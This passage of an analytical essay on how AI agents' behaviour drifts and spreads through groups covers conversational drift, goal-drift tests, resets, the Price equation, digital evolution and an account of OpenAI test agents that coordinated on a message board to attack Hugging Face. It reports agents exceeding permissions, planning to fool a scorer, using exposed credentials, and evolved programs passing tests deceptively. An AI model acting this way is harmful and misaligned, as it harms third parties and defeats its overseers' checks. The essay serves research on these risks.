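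### Feedback between a system and its users

The refund agent changed because a customer liked what it did. Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, describes more generally how this might happen over a long conversation with one user. The system responds to the literal content of each message and to an unstated meaning it infers from everything said before. At first there is little to infer from, so the literal message largely determines the answer. But the system's own answers stay in the conversation, and it draws later inferences from them too. If the user approves of them, similar answers accumulate. Eventually the system relies more on its earlier conclusions about the user than on what the user has just written.

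In Yao's main example, an exhausted employee says several times that she does not want to write a report that night. The system has inferred from earlier conversations that she is afraid of losing her job, so it interprets each refusal as a request for an easier way to write the report. Finally, it cites the fact that she is still in the chat as evidence that she wants to finish. By this stage, correcting the system makes the drift worse, because it treats each new objection as further evidence for its old conclusion. Yao holds that earlier corrections can slow the drift but never reverse it, because the uncorrected answers remain in the conversation, and that only ending the conversation stops it.

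Some drift might come from users who are tired and send mixed signals. Yao uses "structural drift" to mean the drift that would remain with a perfectly rational user in a very simple setting. As evidence for it, Yao cites a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues (2026), in which an ideal reasoner talks to a flattering chatbot and still comes to believe something false. This is weak support for drift in the system, because the result is about the user's beliefs, and a chatbot that flattered at a constant rate from its first day could mislead the user without changing its own behaviour.

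The rest of the account is untested, as Yao acknowledges. It also assumes that the system picks whichever answer will keep the user talking, which may be true of only some products. The claim that drift only ever grows looks too strong, because Claude Opus 4.1 stayed steady in ContextEcho, although that test used programming sessions rather than personal conversations. Yao's account is most useful for explaining why a user might not notice drift, because the system seems more and more helpful as it drifts.

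Drift of this kind ends with the conversation unless something carries it over, such as a memory or further training on users' ratings. That training could spread a habit formed with some users to all of them.

### Whether agents keep their goals

Recent tests, however, mostly suggest that agents do not soon lose sight of what their operators asked for. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) had agents build three-dimensional computer games from written specifications, starting from an empty folder. A typical build took hours and about a thousand calls to the model, and the software condensed the agent's history several times. The researchers sampled actions from each quarter of the work and had a language model judge whether each action still served the task. For GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, between 96 and 100 per cent of the sampled actions did.

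On the largest games, Kimi K3 did worst in the first quarter of the build, at 84.5 per cent, and then improved, which is the opposite of drift. GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan less closely near the end, but nearly all its departures still served the goal, and they often reflected approved increases in scope. But nobody tried to talk these agents out of building a game. Each build also started afresh, so the test does not cover what an agent learns over many tasks.

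*Inherited Goal Drift* tested agents under pressure to depart from their instructions. The agents ran a simulated investment fund and were told to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to favour the environment. For a fully invested fund, the drift score is the share of money in stocks that don't fit the instructed goal. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models' scores stayed at essentially zero.

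The newer models did less well when they took over the fund from GPT-4o-mini with the record of its drift in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Others identified the right goal but failed to pursue it fully, for example by investing new money correctly without selling the old shares. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in every version of the trading test. Most models recovered well in a simulated emergency room, so the effect depends heavily on the setting. Still, a model that keeps its goal when it starts fresh may lose it after reading a record of another model's drift, and agents with long memories rarely start fresh.

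Whether a model resists pressure also depends on which values the pressure appeals to. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents readily abandoned rules that conflicted with security or privacy, but upheld those two values when pressed to violate them. Violations tended to increase over time. The strong form of the argument needs drift to have a direction, and here it does, although the drift is towards values that many people would endorse.

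Sometimes an agent appears to have lost its goal when it was never given the rule it broke. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), agents broke the rules in 2 of 15 runs when the operator had stated the constraints, and in 13 when the operator had not. The study also found that every agent under pressure searched for contacts it should not use, though only about one in seven acted on the results. A test that counted only completed violations would have missed most of these searches.

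In other failures, the system loses competence rather than adopting a new aim. In Vending-Bench, a simulation in which agents run a vending-machine business, capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it becomes increasingly confused and rarely recovers. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, notes that these collapses are not clearly linked to the model's context filling up.

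An agent could also score perfectly on a test of whether it keeps its goal and still exceed its permissions. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, the models that completed more than 90 per cent of their tasks exceeded their permissions in 43 to 61 per cent of runs, usually by collecting data they did not need. The tasks were designed to include tempting shortcuts, so these rates are weak evidence of how often agents do this in ordinary use.

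### Systems that cannot change

Operators can probably avoid much of this problem. If an operator keeps the weights, tools and workflow fixed and clears the memory after every task, f changes nothing, so the agent starts each task as it was at release, with a drift score of zero. The evidence on memory is consistent with this, since the unsafe choices in the 40 hand-written cases disappeared when the researchers removed the memory.

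Without these changes, a system also loses the improvement that made them attractive. With its original code, the Darwin Gödel Machine would still solve 20 per cent of its benchmark tasks instead of 50. The office system would ask about the same screenshots every morning, and a customer service agent would know nothing about a complaint from the day before. This may be a small loss for a system that sorts invoices, but a system that manages a year-long project might be useless if it lost its memory each night.

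Behaviour can also change within a task, before any reset. This hardly mattered when tasks took a few minutes, but an agent that works for days on one project may accumulate more context than earlier agents did in a month.

### Resets, frozen versions and retests

**A reset** returns the agent to an earlier state. Clearing the conversation is enough to reverse the kind of drift Yao describes, and clearing the memory should be enough for the refund agent. Neither affects weights that have changed through training, or tools the agent has saved elsewhere. A reset also doesn't change the agent's surroundings, so if customers still give high ratings for refunds, the agent may learn the same behaviour again, as the delivery robots did within a week.

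The operator also has to know which earlier state was safe. For the refund agent, the state at round 50 is an obvious choice, but the self-trained models declined gradually, so any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, and an earlier one would throw away more useful learning. Shao and colleagues recommend logging every self-modification, marking versions that have passed safety tests, and checking beforehand that the rollback works.

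Freezing a version usually means fixing the model's weights. This prevents drift through further training by the operator or the maker, as long as the maker keeps the old version available, but the other three parts can still change. SE-Agent had the same weights when it refused 159 malicious requests as when it refused 87. A customer whose contract guarantees a fixed model could therefore still have an agent that drifts. Freezing all four parts prevents more drift, but it also prevents repairs, so a fault present at release stays until someone decides to unfreeze the system.

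**Retesting** can detect drift however it arises, but only if the tests cover the behaviour that changed and the testers examine the whole agent, with its current memory and tools. Retesting the model alone would have found nothing wrong with SE-Agent. Monthly tests are frequent enough for a slow decline, but the refund agent changed within ten conversations and could have handled thousands more before the next test.

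Some changes are hard to find even when tests are run at the right time. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which later training on harmless material made models' misbehaviour disappear from general tests, but the models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled their earlier harmful training. A firm that retrained a misaligned model and then ran its usual tests could wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem. Some agents in *Inherited Goal Drift* also showed signs of recognising that they were being tested, which makes good results less reassuring.

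Even a clear difference between two rounds of tests needs interpretation. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that military testing has no agreed criterion for goal drift. An agent that changes its priorities after new intelligence arrives may be adapting as its commanders would wish or may have misunderstood their intent, and the test results could look the same in both cases. Shao and colleagues propose running safety tests before each self-modification takes effect, which would at least keep changes that fail the tests out of service. An agent that adds to its memory after every task would then need testing after every task, and operators may well prefer to test less often.

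## How changed behaviour spreads through many systems

A technician can repair one agent that has learned to ignore stop instructions, but the habit matters far more if it reaches thousands of agents. It can spread by imitation, as it did through the delivery robots' pooled notes, or by selection, if successful agents are copied more often and the copies keep the habit. An operator could start selection unintentionally, for example by giving each week's new agents the memory files of the previous week's most productive ones.

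### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, an American working in London, published an equation that separates selection from change within individuals. Biologists use it for genes and body size, but it applies to any population whose members descend from earlier ones:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

For agents that may ignore stop instructions, the terms have these meanings:

- z is an agent's trait: 1 if it ignores stop instructions and 0 if it obeys them.
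- z̄ is the average of z, which here is the share of agents with the habit. Δz̄ is the change in that share from one round to the next.
- w is the number of agents in the next round that descend from a given agent, counting the agent itself if it is still running. w̄ is the average of w.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, or the average of w × z minus w̄ × z̄. It is positive if agents with the habit leave more descendants.
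- Δz is the average trait of an agent's descendants minus the agent's own trait.
- E(w × Δz) is the average of w × Δz over all agents, so an agent with many descendants counts for more.

The covariance measures selection, and the rest of the equation measures change within each line of descent, whether from imitation, an agent's own learning or a technician's repair. In the delivery fleet, each robot's only descendant is itself, so the covariance is zero and the pushing spreads entirely through changes within the robots.

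The equation tallies changes in behaviour without showing whether an agent learned a habit from a neighbour or on its own. Forecasting more than one round ahead requires further assumptions about w and Δz.

### A thousand agents

Take 1,000 agents, ten of which ignore stop instructions. These ten complete 20 per cent more tasks because they never pause, and the operator's software makes copies in proportion to tasks completed. An obedient agent leaves one copy on average, and a carrier of the habit leaves 1.2. Then:

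- w̄ = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1.2 = 1.002
- Cov(w, z) = 0.01 × 1.2 − 1.002 × 0.01 = 0.00198
- Δz̄ = 0.00198/1.002, or about 0.002

In the first round, the share of agents that ignore stop instructions rises from 1 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. Probably nobody would notice two more agents in a thousand. But the ratio of these agents to the others grows by a factor of 1.2 every round. It starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 1 to 1 after t rounds, where 1.2ᵗ = 99, so t is about 25. If the software makes copies once a day, half the agents ignore stop instructions within a month.

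Suppose that 1 per cent of the other agents also pick up the habit each round. For them the average Δz is 0.01, so E(w × Δz) is 0.99 × 1 × 0.01, or 0.0099. This is five times the covariance, so at first imitation adds five times as much as selection.

| Round | Selection only | Imitation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 5.9% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 10.5% | 25.8% |
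| 15 | 13.5% | 14.9% | 49.7% |
| 25 | 49.1% | 23.0% | 87.5% |

In the example, selection contributes more to the spread than imitation once carriers exceed 5 per cent of the population, because the imitation rate is fixed at 1 per cent however many carriers there are. Real imitation probably speeds up as a habit becomes common. If each obedient agent watched one random agent per round and copied the habit if that agent had it, 1 per cent would again switch in the first round, but about half the population would have the habit after six rounds, even without selection.

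Imitation also makes the habit much harder to remove. Without it, deleting one carrier in six each round cancels the growth (1.2 × 5/6 = 1), and deleting more than that reverses the spread. With imitation at 1 per cent, new carriers keep appearing. If the operator deleted half the carriers every round, their share would still settle at about 1.3 per cent, and holding it at 1 per cent would require deleting about 55 per cent of them each round.

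While carriers are few, chance can stop the behaviour from spreading. If the number of copies per carrier varies randomly around its average (a Poisson distribution), a single carrier's line dies out about 69 per cent of the time, despite its 20 per cent advantage. With ten carriers, all the lines die out only about 2 per cent of the time. A large population is more exposed than a small one because it produces more first carriers, and only one of their lines has to become established.

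### Evolution in Tierra and Avida

Programs can evolve by selection. The classic demonstration is Tierra, a simulated computer that the American ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and released it in Tierra, which occasionally flipped bits at random. When its memory filled up, Tierra deleted mainly the oldest programs and those that had made errors, so programs that copied themselves quickly left more descendants.

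Programs that Ray had not written soon began to appear in the memory. The first were parasites of 45 instructions, which had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbour's copy of it instead. Programs that resisted the parasites appeared next, followed by programs that took the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves.

Avida, which Chris Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown began in 1993, also rewards programs for useful work. A program that performs a logical operation on its inputs gets more processor time, so it can copy itself sooner. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues reported an experiment with 50 populations, whose common ancestor could copy itself but could not do any logic. The researchers rewarded all nine operations, and programs in 23 of the populations evolved the ability to perform the hardest one. That ability did not evolve in any of 50 populations when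 they rewarded only the hardest operation and not the simpler steps towards it.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in Avida that bears more directly on drift. Ofria wanted to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then rose anyway. The surviving programs did not copy themselves when they received the test inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly elsewhere. Ofria then made the test inputs resemble the normal ones. Programs evolved that performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, at random, so some of them still passed. The programs needed no intention to deceive, because Ofria's test was itself a form of selection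 that favoured whatever passed it.

The self-copying programs in Tierra and Avida show that unplanned behaviour can spread by selection alone, but they are a poor basis for estimating how fast it would spread among today's agents. Their designers chose instruction sets in which a random change often leaves a working program, whereas a random change to ordinary software usually breaks it. The programs also ran for thousands of generations in an environment built for copying. These experiments leave open whether people will keep control of copying among real AI systems.

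### The exact-copying objection

The American AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that machines would evolve much at all. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), he responded to the claim that limited resources and competing actors that pass on their characteristics are enough to create selection pressure. He used the covariance in the Price equation to ask how much pressure they create. Corporations compete and sometimes spin off new ones, but a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely, so the effects of selection fade within a few generations. DNA is copied far more accurately, with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation.

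Yudkowsky's main example was a microscopic machine that builds copies of itself. Designers could encrypt its instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble all of them. Every working copy would then be identical, so there would be no variation and therefore no covariance. An assembly error might still pass from machine to machine outside the instructions, but it would probably make little difference to the rate of copying. He imagined an error that shortens the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. The faulty machines would need about 660 million generations, or some 21,000 years, to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half. But a population that doubled every 1,000 seconds would use up every atom on Earth in fewer than 170 generations.

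This objection is strong for model weights, which are digital files. Operators can check that a copy is exact, and a random error is unlikely to help the model get more tasks or copies. But agents with identical weights can still differ in memory, tools and workflow. Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused far fewer malicious requests once it had memories of ordinary repair work, so a population of such agents, each with its own work history, would vary widely.

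Whether selection can act on this variation depends on what the operator copies. If each new agent starts with the standard weights and an empty memory, it inherits none of its parent's habits, and Yudkowsky's argument holds. If the software also copies the memory files, the agent inherits its parent's memories exactly, so copying preserves the differences between agents even though it keeps their weights uniform.

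Many systems may fall between these cases because each copy receives a summary of its parent's memory. Suppose a copy inherits the habit of ignoring stop instructions with probability h. In the example of 1,000 agents, carriers then multiply by 1.2 × h each round, so the habit spreads by selection only if h is above 5/6. If the summaries happened to lose the habit in more than one copy in six, it would stop spreading even if the operator didn't know about it.

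Yudkowsky also listed conditions that evolution needs to produce complex adaptations, including heritable variation that affects copying, frequent births and many repetitions. But dangerous behaviour may not require complex adaptations. A commenter on the essay described self-copying machines with a circuit that switches off their replication. A single mutation that broke the circuit would be enough for exponential growth. Ignoring stop instructions is a change of this kind, because the agent loses a restraint and needs no new ability.

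Language-model agents write their notes and tools for a purpose, so a much larger share of these will be useful than of the random bit flips in Tierra. Yudkowsky made a similar point about corporations, whose complex features come mainly from human intelligence, while the market only determines which firms survive. When agents design their own improvements, a few rounds of selection could spread a habit that random mutation might never have produced.

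Yudkowsky is right that copying and competition do not guarantee evolution. A practical defence follows from his argument, which is to copy only the tested weights and discard everything the agents have learned since. This does not prevent imitation, because identical agents can still learn from one another once they are running. Identical weights may help a habit spread, since an example that persuades one agent will probably persuade the rest.

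### When agents learn that breaking a rule pays

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report the most direct tests of imitation among AI agents in *Alignment Tipping Process*, their term for a shift in which an agent, or a group of agents, stops following its training and starts following whatever has recently brought rewards. They tested several models, some with extra training in the desired behaviour, using two methods for that training. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), it writes several responses to the same problem and learns to favour those that score higher than the others.

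In one experiment, a single agent solved mathematical problems. It could write a program to help, which lost it 0.7 points, or reason without one, which lost it 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The agent solved between one and five easy problems, drew lessons from the rewards and then faced a hard problem. The researchers tested 157 hard problems this way.

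| Model | Used the tool, no easy problems | Used the tool, five easy problems | Correct, no easy problems | Correct, five easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

The models trained to use the tool lost the habit at least as fast as the others. They learned to avoid it, which is correct for easy problems, where using it loses half a point, but they applied this too widely. On a hard problem worth 5 points, the tool is worth using if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. But the paper's example prompt offers only 1.2 points for an olympiad problem, so the tool would have to raise that chance by about 42 percentage points. If the agents in the experiment saw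 the same prompt, some of them may have had a good reason to stop using the tool. The result is also a loss of competence rather than a new aim.

The experiment on imitation used eight agents based on Qwen3-8B. In each of three rounds, every agent chose whether to "collude", then saw the others' choices and the result. If enough agents colluded, their capital grew by 20 per cent. If too few did, the colluders lost 20 per cent and the others kept what they had. The researchers had trained some versions of the model not to collude.

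With a threshold of four, 76.8 per cent of the untrained agents colluded in the first round, compared with 57.1 per cent after DPO and 35.7 per cent after GRPO. Collusion rose in later rounds, including among the trained agents. In one run with GRPO-trained agents, five of the eight colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. With thresholds of six or eight, early attempts usually failed, and collusion often fell almost to zero. The size of the reward mattered less than the threshold. Whether the training kept collusion low therefore depended largely on whether the first few attempts to collude succeeded.

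The word "collusion" makes the behaviour sound worse than it was. In the example prompt, colluding means investing in a shared pool, and a successful investment raises the capital of all agents, including those that kept their money. Han and colleagues had trained the agents not to invest, so the experiment shows a harmless behaviour spreading against the agents' training.

These rules also suggest that the agents were imitating one another more than calculating. An agent gains by investing only when exactly three others do. If four or more others invest, it receives the 20 per cent anyway. Five agents invested in the first round, so a purely selfish agent had little reason to become the sixth, but more joined afterwards.

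In the third experiment, eight agents bargained from opposing sides, for example as nightclub owners who wanted a higher noise limit and residents who wanted a lower one. A violation was a proposal that did not move the limit in the agent's assigned direction. Violations were most common in lopsided groups, such as one agent against seven. They increased over six rounds among GPT-4.1-mini agents and untrained Qwen3-4B agents. They stayed consistently low among agents with DPO training, which is an exception to the paper's general conclusion that current training offers little protection. Some violations may also have been sensible compromises, because the rules rewarded agents when the final limit was close to their own proposal.

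### Conventions that no agent was built to prefer

A group can also adopt a habit that no member had at the start. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each step, two randomly selected agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. They won 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent had a memory of its last five games but no information that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the group agreed on a single letter within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

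Some letters won much more often than others, even when single agents showed no preference. The researchers traced the cause in a simpler game with two letters, Q and M. On its first move, Llama-3.1-70B chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Agents almost always kept their letter after a match and almost always switched after a mismatch. But the model responded slightly differently to different histories, and by the third game this had raised the share of M choices to about 56 per cent. M therefore appeared in more successful games, which made agents more likely to choose it again, and most groups settled on it.

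An inspector who tested one agent with an empty memory would have measured 50.8 per cent and reported no bias. The bias appears only as agents build up memories of one another, so a baseline for a population has to include group tests. Agents with different memories also made different choices, even though they all had the same weights.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the letter the group had not adopted, to see how many it would take to change the convention. The number needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent of the group, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. One Llama-3.1 convention was so weak that the group abandoned it without any such agents. In a drifting population, a few agents whose behaviour had changed and that no longer learned from others could have the same effect, without anyone planting them.

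### Larger groups and habits that outlast their cause

Small groups may be a misleading guide to large ones. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interaction between agents can strengthen a model's bias, create a new one or override an existing one, and that the effect does not grow steadily with group size. For some pairs of words, Llama agents reach agreement in small groups but stay permanently split in a large one.

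A later study, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026), simulated up to 100,000 agents. Querying a live model for every move would have been too expensive, so the study used tables of the choices that four models make in each possible state of memory. It also varied which agents could meet. Sparse networks, where each agent has only a few partners, slowed agreement by up to 12 times. In a few cases, the network also changed which option won. GPT-4o agents that could all meet one another usually settled on "she" over "he", but agents with four fixed partners usually settled on "he".

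Better-connected agents had much more influence. In networks with a few very well-connected agents, stubborn agents in the best-connected positions could overturn a convention when they made up about 3 per cent of the population. The median share needed was 16 per cent when they were placed at random and 35 per cent when they held the least connected positions. Passaro and colleagues note that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is highly hierarchical. A memory that every agent reads, like the delivery fleet's pooled notes, is even better connected, as was the message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026. A bad habit recorded there would probably spread faster than one passed between neighbours, although this study did not test shared memories.

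A habit can also persist after its cause has gone. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, told agents how many others supported each of two opinions and asked which one they supported. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, nearly all the results fitted one formula:

P(m) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

P is the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion, and m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if everyone supports the second opinion to +1 if everyone supports the first. β is how strongly agents follow the majority, h is their own leaning towards the first opinion, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1.

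Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.25. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first opinion about 73 per cent of the time. But if 90 per cent of the group already supports the second opinion, m is −0.8 and the probability P of choosing the first falls to 0.10. The majority for the second opinion therefore persists, even though every member leans towards the first. In tests on the model Gemma 3 27B, groups could get stuck in this way on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs.

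In one test, the researchers added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50, waited for the majority to change and then removed the stubborn agents. The group kept its new opinion, even though the agents had no memory of earlier rounds. In another test, where the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, the group returned to its original opinion after the researchers removed 225 stubborn agents, because the model's own leaning was strong enough. De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it departs from its usual tendency, so their results are about whether a new opinion lasts and do not show that it is harmful.

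Removing the agent that started a habit may not remove the habit, and restoring the old behaviour can take far more effort than it took to displace it. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured how large a stubborn minority has to be to move a population from one convention to another and back. For one pair of conventions among DeepSeek agents, 3 per cent was enough in one direction, but the return required more than 63 per cent. It also found that a population can sometimes reach a convention more easily through an intermediate one, which could help both attackers and people trying to restore safe behaviour.

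These experiments on conventions and opinions used copies of a single model, and nothing depended on the outcome. A population of different models might resist a habit that spreads easily among identical ones. Refusing to stop also differs from choosing between two letters because developers train models against it, which corresponds to a strong leaning h in the formula. The energy example suggests that a strong enough leaning can bring a group back without help. The technicians who restored 200 of the 5,000 delivery robots had no such leaning to rely on, and those 200, 4 per cent of the fleet, were too few to change the habits of the rest.

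## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

The largest known case of behaviour spreading among AI agents began in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a routine test of how well its models could break into software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to write to one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

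Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by three outside researchers. Two are from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one is from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### From a request for help to an attack

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to extract a secret string, called a flag. The instructions ruled out any other method. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could install software from an internal store called Artifactory. The store did not keep its users apart, so each agent could see traces left by the others.

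The runs began on 7 July. Late the next evening, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 left a message in the store asking for ideas. It had concluded that the flaw in its task could not yield the flag. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many of these early messages were about solving the tasks properly, although the agents were not supposed to cooperate.

Within an hour of the first message, one agent had worked out how the flags were probably generated, and another later confirmed it. The agents could now produce the right answer to every task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected a scorer to go through their records and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, but by 10 July most of the messages on the board were about how to fool this scorer.

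The attack grew out of that project. The agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs or clues about the scorer. On the morning of 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and another agent repeated the attack and posted it. At that point, about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were working against Hugging Face, and within hours over 90 per cent were. By late afternoon they were running their own commands on the company's servers, and they later copied private data and four private code repositories.

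In the early hours of 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. By then the agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files but still had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

### Impossible tasks

Many of the tasks had no honest solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

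Agents with solvable tasks could finish and stop, while those with impossible tasks kept looking for a solution. OpenAI had also trained the main model in the attack to be persistent. The longer OpenAI allowed an agent to work, the more likely it was to take part in the board. The effects of difficulty and time are hard to separate, because agents with impossible tasks also used more of their allowed time.

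Better tests would help, but agents outside laboratories also run into missing files and broken tools. In May, during training, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a task that depended on a protein database it could not reach. The agent left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and these grew into an earlier message board without a hacking test to prompt it.

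### Agents that gave assignments

About ten hours after PHASEONE10841's first message, a second agent arrived with the same impossible task and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent its notes to the second agent, which took charge. The second agent sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed on parts of their work to others. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the second agent.

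The coordinator also appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. When one agent hesitated, another told it that it had already lost its chance of a score, but the experiment's result would save hundreds. The hesitant agent appears to have agreed.

This looks like a chain of command, but most agents seem to have joined the attack without orders. METR had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

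| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' work | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nobody checked these labels carefully, but if they are roughly right, three-quarters of the agents read about an opportunity and took it. The coordinator from 9 July was not among the attack's main organisers, and its share of assignments had fallen to about 5 per cent by 11 July as other agents took over the organising. Activity dropped after the main organisers stopped on 12 July, but many ordinary agents stopped at the same time, so the drop is poor evidence of how much the organisers mattered.

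### Agents that knew and carried on

The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. In a sample of only 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of the test. One agent justified going ahead by writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR gives no total for refusals, but it describes one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and took no part in it. Another decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. In a third case, an agent asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system, and the agent that had asked dropped the plan. The agent that vetoed the email had itself found the Hugging Face credentials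 and the first way into the servers.

The veto suggests that agents can also spread restraint through a message board, since a single objection was enough. METR reports no comparable objection to the attack itself. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none tried. Some thought it was not their job, and others saw no way to reach anyone. This count is more reliable than the finding about scope because it comes from a search of all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts.

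Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent took part. At most 53 did not, and some of those may have been busy with their own tasks. Outright refusal was probably rare, but nobody has published a count.

These figures cover only agents that encountered the board. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 1,200 participants were at most 6 per cent of the agents launched. The others may have solved their tasks, given up honestly or cheated in some other way. They may also never have found the board, in which case their good behaviour is little evidence of how they would have acted among the agents there.

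### Whether the agents drifted

Nobody at OpenAI decided that its agents should attack another company, so the case meets one part of the definition of behavioural drift. The definition also requires a baseline of approved behaviour to depart from. About 95 per cent of the attackers had none, because they ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released product, but OpenAI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking so that the test would measure its full ability.

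There is also no sign that the models' weights changed during the July runs. The agents did gain new information and encounter other agents. Those that arrived on 11 July joined the attack very quickly, without going through the stages that had taken more than two days on the board. This suggests that the models were ready from the start to behave this way in these surroundings, like the agents in earlier tests that exceeded their permissions nearly every time they started afresh.

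On 6 July, after the agents had used a message board to help them take over Artifactory, OpenAI replaced the store with a clean copy, which incidentally erased every message. The runs resumed on the evening of the 7th, and by the afternoon of the 8th the agents were leaving messages for one another again. PHASEONE10841, unaware of this new board, invented another a few hours later. Clearing the shared memory did not make the agents work in isolation again, because the same models in the same environment twice came up with the same idea.

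The main model had changed before July, during its training. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that produced it and found that the model increasingly probed and exploited systems outside its tasks. Some of these attempts succeeded and earned a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. The refund agent's high rating had a similar effect, but the rewards in OpenAI's training run changed the model's weights. Unsanctioned messages between agents stayed about equally common overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

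OpenAI chose the training but not this result. Still, the change came before any baseline, so it counts as a fault present from the start. It would have counted as drift if OpenAI had released an earlier version of the model and then updated it. Only OpenAI has examined how the behaviour arose in training, because METR's terms of reference excluded that question.

The case for drift is stronger if one treats the agents on the board as a single system and their first evening as an informal baseline. Their joint behaviour changed a great deal after that evening, nobody responsible for them chose the change, and parts of it outlasted the agents that began it. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. Other agents rediscovered the message board after 13 July and adopted its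 method of signing messages. Restarting every agent would not have removed these habits, because Artifactory preserved them.

### What spread and how

The evidence is strongest for step 2, the spread of changes from one system to another. One small convention is unusually easy to trace. On 9 July an agent created a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody ever did. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea. A third agent set up a folder about eight hours after that. Seven minutes later a fourth agent inspected the third's folder and copied the idea, deciding to use "this new convention".

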